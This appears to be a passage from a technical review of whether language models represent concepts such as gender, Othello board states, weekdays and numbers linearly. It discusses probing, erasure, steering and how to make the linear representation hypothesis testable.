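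Steering at the late heads moved the scores towards one gender or the other, as expected. Steering at the embeddings, in either direction, shrank the score difference between the two documents towards zero. If the score responded linearly, reversing the direction would reverse the effect, so the layers in between must process the change nonlinearly, even though the vector itself was a simple difference. The late heads also carry information about matching search terms, so steering there might change more than gender.

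*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) intervenes on individual neurons instead of a direction spread over all of them. It identifies separate masculine, feminine and gender-neutral neurons, which typically make up less than 0.5% of the network and are mostly in its early layers. Masking them changes the gender of the generated text. Setting a neuron to zero deletes one coordinate, so masking these neurons is also a linear deletion, but of several dimensions. Because the method includes gender-neutral language, it can detect structure that a single male–female direction would not capture.

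Steering vectors can also test whether gender affects a model's decisions. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) pushes a model's hidden states towards masculine or feminine in small steps while the model performs a decision task. It builds the vector from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect common gender stereotypes and traits. If a decision changes, the cause could be the model's representation of a person's gender or of traits such as gentleness. The intervention therefore has the same problem of definition as probes.

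### How far a linear subspace can suffice

In the last layer, a linear subspace can contain all the information that determines the model's choice between some gendered words. The odds of "queen" against "king" depend on the context vector only through its dot product with γ(queen) − γ(king). If the differences for all male/female pairs were exactly parallel, deleting that one direction from the context vector would make the two words in each pair equally likely in every context. A nonlinear classifier might still recover gender from what remained, but that information would not affect these choices. The real differences are not exactly parallel, so making the words equally likely in every pair may require deleting more directions, though never more than the number of pairs.

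A subspace that controls pronouns and titles may not be enough to control stereotyped completions. After the same deletion, a model might still write "gown" more often than "suit" about a woman, because the difference between the vectors for those words need not be parallel to the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king". A model's choice among many words can also reveal gender when no single linear score does, as in the earlier example of a plane divided into quarters.

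The guarantee does not hold in earlier layers. A linear probe does not give an upper bound on the information that a model could use if later layers can compute nonlinear functions, although *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes what a probe finds as such a bound. For example, if the square of a coordinate reveals gender, a feed-forward block could approximate that square and store it along a new direction. A linear probe could then read gender in the next layer even though it could not in the previous one.

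Some evidence suggests that models recover information in this way. Elazar and colleagues removed information about coarse parts of speech from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on later layers. When they removed it from one of the first seven layers and left the words visible, the probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the information may have come from BERT's special tokens, which they had not altered. When they hid the words and removed the information from the second layer, later layers recovered much less of it, with probe accuracies of 33% to 42%.

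Information can also be encoded linearly but spread over several positions in the text. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes an experiment by Hao and Linzen (2023) on how BERT chooses singular or plural verbs. BERT relied on linear encodings of the subject's number, which were concentrated at the subject in early layers, spread across positions in middle layers, and at the verb in later ones. If gender works similarly, deleting the gender direction at only one position could leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

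The results support the claim that editing a linear subspace for gender is enough to change many word choices, but they don't show that gender information outside the subspace has no effect on the model. A direct test would compare LEACE with a nonlinear method, using each separately to remove gender from the same middle layer at every position. If the model's pronouns and stereotyped completions depended equally little on the text's gender in both cases, the model would not be using the gender information that LEACE leaves behind, even though classifiers can detect it. The test would need to control for other information the nonlinear method destroys, since the autoencoder and Obliviator both made professions harder to predict.

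## Other concepts, and what "linear" is taken to mean

A linear probe can read gender and a linear edit can change many of a model's word choices, but nonlinear classifiers can still read gender after researchers delete a small linear subspace. Studies of board positions, weekdays, numbers and the order of symbols in a list have produced similarly mixed results. The information the model needs is clearer in these cases than it is for gender, so it is easier to see how much a finding of "linear" or "nonlinear" depends on the researcher's choice of label and test.

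### One board, two labels

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it between two of their own. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained on lists of moves to predict legal next moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could recover the board from the model's hidden states but linear probes did badly, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

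In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each Othello disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares were 62% to 75% accurate, depending on the layer, while always guessing the most likely state was 62% accurate. Nonlinear probes reached 98.7%. With the new labels, linear probes were 91% to 99.6% accurate. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical figures.

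The two labels are related by multiplication. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = 1. If a model stores m and t in two coordinates, black discs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). When all four cases are equally common, the average position for each colour is (0, 0), so colour is linearly guarded even without any erasure. A nonlinear probe can multiply the coordinates to read the colour perfectly, but its success would not mean that the model stores anything nonlinearly.

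Nanda and colleagues confirmed with an intervention that the model uses the new labels. They added a "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector to the hidden states and compared the predicted moves with those legal on the altered board. When they flipped a disc's colour, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. An earlier method that edited the states with a nonlinear probe averaged 0.12 errors.

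They also caution that whether a representation is linear can depend on which feature is considered natural. Suppose a model of physics has a neuron that stores the squared distance between two objects, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

Changing the labels cannot settle the dispute about gender as neatly as it did for Othello. Linear probes failed to classify discs as black or white, but they classify gender as male or female almost perfectly, and problems appear only after erasure. Still, a model might track relations such as whether two people in a text have the same gender, and a male/female probe would miss these, just as the first Othello probes missed "mine" and "yours".

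### Circles, helices and curves

Weekdays repeat, so a straight line is an awkward way to represent them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which break each hidden state into a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and looked for groups of similar directions. In both models, they found groups in which the days of the week and the months of the year lie in a circle.

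A circle fits in a plane, which is a two-dimensional linear subspace, but a single direction cannot represent it. If the days of the week run clockwise around a circle with Monday at the top, Tuesday and Sunday are at the same height, as are Wednesday and Saturday, so the horizontal coordinate is needed to tell the days in each pair apart. Engels and colleagues call such a concept irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might together be reducible, since each could vary without the other.

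To test whether models use the circle, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the hidden state for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model can compute with it.

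The paper's first title was *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. In a footnote to the later version, Engels and colleagues accept that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and maintain only that they are not one-dimensional.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, the only model they studied, calculates months by ordinary addition rather than by turning the circle. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never gave a month. They found the circle at the word "August" and again in late layers at the end of the question, but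 could not find it where the addition happens. The intervention by Engels and colleagues therefore shows that the circle carries the day or month into the calculation, but not that the calculation is a rotation.

Numbers have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the hidden state for a number a as a matrix multiplied by the list

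(a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …),

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry is a straight line and each pair is a circle, so the whole is a generalised helix. With T = 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a position on the circle, and the straight line separates them.

They tested the fit by running GPT-J on one addition problem and replacing the hidden state for the operand *a* with the fitted helix for a different number. This raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual hidden state of that number and 6.13 for equally many principal components. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition. The helix did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving for *x*, so the model may represent numbers in other ways too.

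The helix is curved, and Kantamneni and Tegmark count it as evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis. But it occupies at most nine dimensions, and deleting those dimensions harmed GPT-J's addition about as much as deleting the entire hidden state for the number. For gender in GloVe, LEOPARD had to delete more than half of the 300 dimensions to bring a nonlinear classifier's accuracy near chance. These results are only loosely comparable, because the first test measures damage to a calculation and the second measures what a classifier can read. Still, a small linear subspace seems to capture more of this curved concept than anyone has shown one to capture of gender.

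Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer a general theory of such shapes in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, and suppose that each value has its own direction and that nearby values have nearby directions. Years should then form a curve, and colours and dates should form loops. They found the loops in OpenAI text embeddings and the curve in GPT-2, for the years 1900 to 1999. The years fell along the curve in almost their true order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. This is evidence about the curve's shape, but it does not show whether the model uses the curve.

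They also explain that a model might bend a line through extra dimensions because the curve can let later linear operations compute more functions of z. If the state stores only z, any linear function of the state is also linear in z. If it stores z and z², the next layer can also compute any quadratic function of z with a single weighted sum. Polynomial kernels add features for the same reason.

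### Positions coded by size

The hardest case for the linear representation hypothesis comes from recurrent networks, which predate transformers, read one token at a time and keep a single state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained these networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. They found that small networks add a vector for each symbol to the state and mark the symbol's position by the vector's size. They call this an onion representation because the network has to remove the largest vector to read the next one, like peeling an onion.

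Suppose that symbol a has the vector (1, 0) and symbol b has (0, 1), and that the second symbol in a list counts for a tenth as much as the first. The list "ab" becomes (1, 0.1), "ba" becomes (0.1, 1), "aa" becomes (1.1, 0) and "bb" becomes (0, 1.1). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives:

| List | bb | ba | ab | aa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | −1.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

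A cut-off at zero gives the first symbol. The second symbol alternates along the line (b, a, b, a), so no single cut-off can identify it. Once we know the first symbol, we can subtract its vector and get the second from what remains. The network does this as it repeats the list, because it receives each symbol it produces as its next input.

Csordás and colleagues tested three ways of changing one symbol in the stored list. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended list, for states with different numbers of coordinates.

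| Intervention | 64 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a linear subspace for one position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| Swap a linear subspace for two neighbouring symbols | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
| Swap the symbol's vector at the size for its position | 87% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

The smallest networks repeated at least 95% of lists correctly, yet linear subspaces explained almost none of their behaviour. A standard neural-network probe for decoding the whole list at once also failed, and only probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded. As with the failed transfer between kernels, success depended on the kind of nonlinearity.

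The networks were tiny, the task was artificial, and onion representations suit lists that a network reads back in order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn such representations too, because large language models also have to fit many features into limited space, but did not test this.

### Making the hypothesis testable

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, following an essay by Lewis Smith. The strong version is that networks represent every feature they use as a direction. The onion networks contradict this, and so do the circles if a "direction" must be one-dimensional. The weak version is that networks represent some features as directions. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that the feature was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues treat Park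 and colleagues' subspace, measurement and intervention readings as a third, causal version.

If the subspace could be any size, the hypothesis would be trivially true, because the whole representation space is itself a linear subspace. It is informative that the seven days of the week fit in a plane, but not that they fit in seven dimensions, because any seven points do.

Lee and colleagues propose that each claim should name a model, a location inside it, a feature and a distribution of data. The feature comes with a loss ℓ and a tolerance ε. If h(x) is the representation of an input x and y(x) is its correct label, the feature is linearly represented when there are a matrix W and a vector b with

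E[ℓ(W·h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε.

This covers only whether a linear function can read the feature. A separate condition for whether the model uses the feature requires that a specified change to the representation produce the corresponding change in the output.

Applied to studies of gender, the rule splits one question into several:

| Model and location | Gender label | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
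| GloVe word vectors | Position between "he" and "she" | 15,000 words from the two extremes | Linear classifier over 99% accurate |
| BERT, vector at the start of the text | Gender of the person described | Online biographies | Linear classifier 99.3% accurate |
| French GPT-2 base | Grammatical gender of nouns | French text | Changing one direction does not control agreement |
| LLaMA-2-7B, last layer | Male/female word pairs | Short contexts such as "Long live the" | Adding a vector favours "queen" over "king" |
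| Llama-2-7B, final state of the last token | Gender of the person described | Biographies followed by a fixed cue | Adding a vector gives the target gender in 92.6% of states |

The first two results concern reading gender from the representations, and the other three concern the model's use of it. The results don't contradict each other, because no two rows share the same model, location, label and data. A claim such as "gender is linear in language models" covers all of these rows and many other cases that nobody has tested.

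One gap in the definition is that it would count the weekday circle as linear, although Lee and colleagues list it among the nonlinear representations. A linear map can send a hidden state to its point on the circle, which is how Engels and colleagues found the circle. An ordinary probe can also identify the day. If it scores each day by the dot product of the state with that day's position on the circle, the correct day gets the highest score. The circle fails to meet the definition only if the label is a single number from 1 to 7, which puts Sunday and Monday far apart.

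The definition doesn't cover removal either, which is what the kernel experiments test. To be testable, a claim about removal would also have to state the largest subspace that may be deleted and which classifiers must fail afterwards. For GloVe, deleting one dimension is enough if only linear classifiers have to fail, with failure measured by expected loss, but deleting more than a hundred has not quite been enough to make a small neural network fail.

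### Stored linearly or readable linearly

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. A layer stores features linearly if its state is a weighted sum,

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its storage vector. The features are linearly readable if each one also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with h is close to zᵢ. This requires bᵢ to be nearly perpendicular to the storage vectors of the other features, or their contributions will distort the reading.

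The onion networks, the main counterexample to the strong hypothesis, show that one of the two claims can hold without the other. In the simplified example, the state is exactly a sum of vectors, with (1, 0) for "a in first place", (0.1, 0) for "a in second place" and so on. The list is therefore stored linearly by this definition, which is one precise version of the hypothesis, even though no linear probe can read its second symbol reliably.

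Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a layer needs for its features to be read linearly. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. If any method of reading is allowed, on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough. Linear probes require at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, and on the order of k²·log m are enough. When m is very large, doubling k roughly doubles the first requirement and almost quadruples the second. A layer of fixed width can therefore store combinations of features that the next layer cannot read with linear probes alone. Adding a cut-off or a simple activation function to the probes does not help much.

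This distinction affects what we can infer when a nonlinear classifier recovers gender after linear erasure. In the earlier example of surgeons and nurses, profession and gender each had their own coordinate, so both were stored linearly. After linear erasure, the four groups lay along a line in the order male nurses, female nurses, male surgeons, female surgeons. Gender alternates along this line, as the second symbol does in the onion example, so a nonlinear classifier can recover gender perfectly, even without being given anyone's profession.

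A neural network's 97% accuracy at predicting gender from GloVe after linear erasure could arise in the same way. The difference between the group averages combines gender's own storage vector, if it has one, with the vectors of everything associated with gender. Deleting that mixture may leave part of each vector behind, so the result is weak evidence that gender is *stored* nonlinearly. To distinguish nonlinear storage from these leftovers, researchers would have to identify the other features in the mixture, which male and female labels alone do not reveal.

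### Nonlinear maps that find too much

Nonlinear probes sometimes recover structure that linear ones miss. Hewitt and Manning (2019) found a linear map under which distances between BERT's word vectors match distances in a sentence's grammatical tree. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the linear map with kernels. A Gaussian kernel recovered the trees better in all six languages they tested, with the same number of parameters as the linear probe. They inferred that BERT encodes at least part of its knowledge of syntax nonlinearly. The better fit is evidence of what a probe can read from BERT's vectors, but it does not establish that BERT uses the nonlinear part.

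Very flexible methods can also mislead. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) studied interventions that first pass a model's hidden states through a learned map. It proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, some map will match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, learned maps perfectly matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for a task the models could not do. Such a match is worthless as evidence about the model, because it comes from the map.

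The exhaustive RKHS hypothesis has the same weakness if it allows arbitrary kernels, because a kernel can include the gender label as a feature.

The onion experiments contain a milder example. Csordás and colleagues' nonlinear intervention was 94% accurate on the largest networks, which had a separate linear subspace for each position. They suggest that the learned sizes could imitate how those networks open and close their gates, so the intervention's success there doesn't show that the networks rely on size to mark position. The evidence is stronger for the small networks, because the linear alternatives failed and accuracy dropped to 21% when the researchers stopped the sizes from varying freely with position.

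One defence of linear methods is that they are too simple to learn much by themselves, so their success is evidence about the network. Hewitt and Manning chose a linear probe so that it would not learn to parse sentences by itself. In the Othello study, a linear probe was only 34% to 37% accurate on a randomly initialised network, so its 99% accuracy on the trained network must reflect something that the network learned. Nanda and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn linear features because each neuron can extract the relevant ones with a single matrix multiplication.

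Allowing only linear methods can still mislead. With black and white labels, linear probes failed to find a board state that the model represented linearly, and Csordás and colleagues warn that interpretability research is settling on methods that can find only linear solutions. Researchers can use controls to make nonlinear methods more trustworthy instead of banning them. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to numbers in a random order, the result no longer affected the model's answers, so the formula was not flexible enough to fit just anything.

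How much flexibility is appropriate depends on the claim. To check that an erasure has removed all gender information, researchers should use the strongest classifiers they can train. If any classifier, however complicated, predicts gender accurately on new words, the erasure has failed. To show that a model *represents* gender in a particular nonlinear way, they need a map too simple to create the structure itself and an intervention that changes the model's output as predicted.
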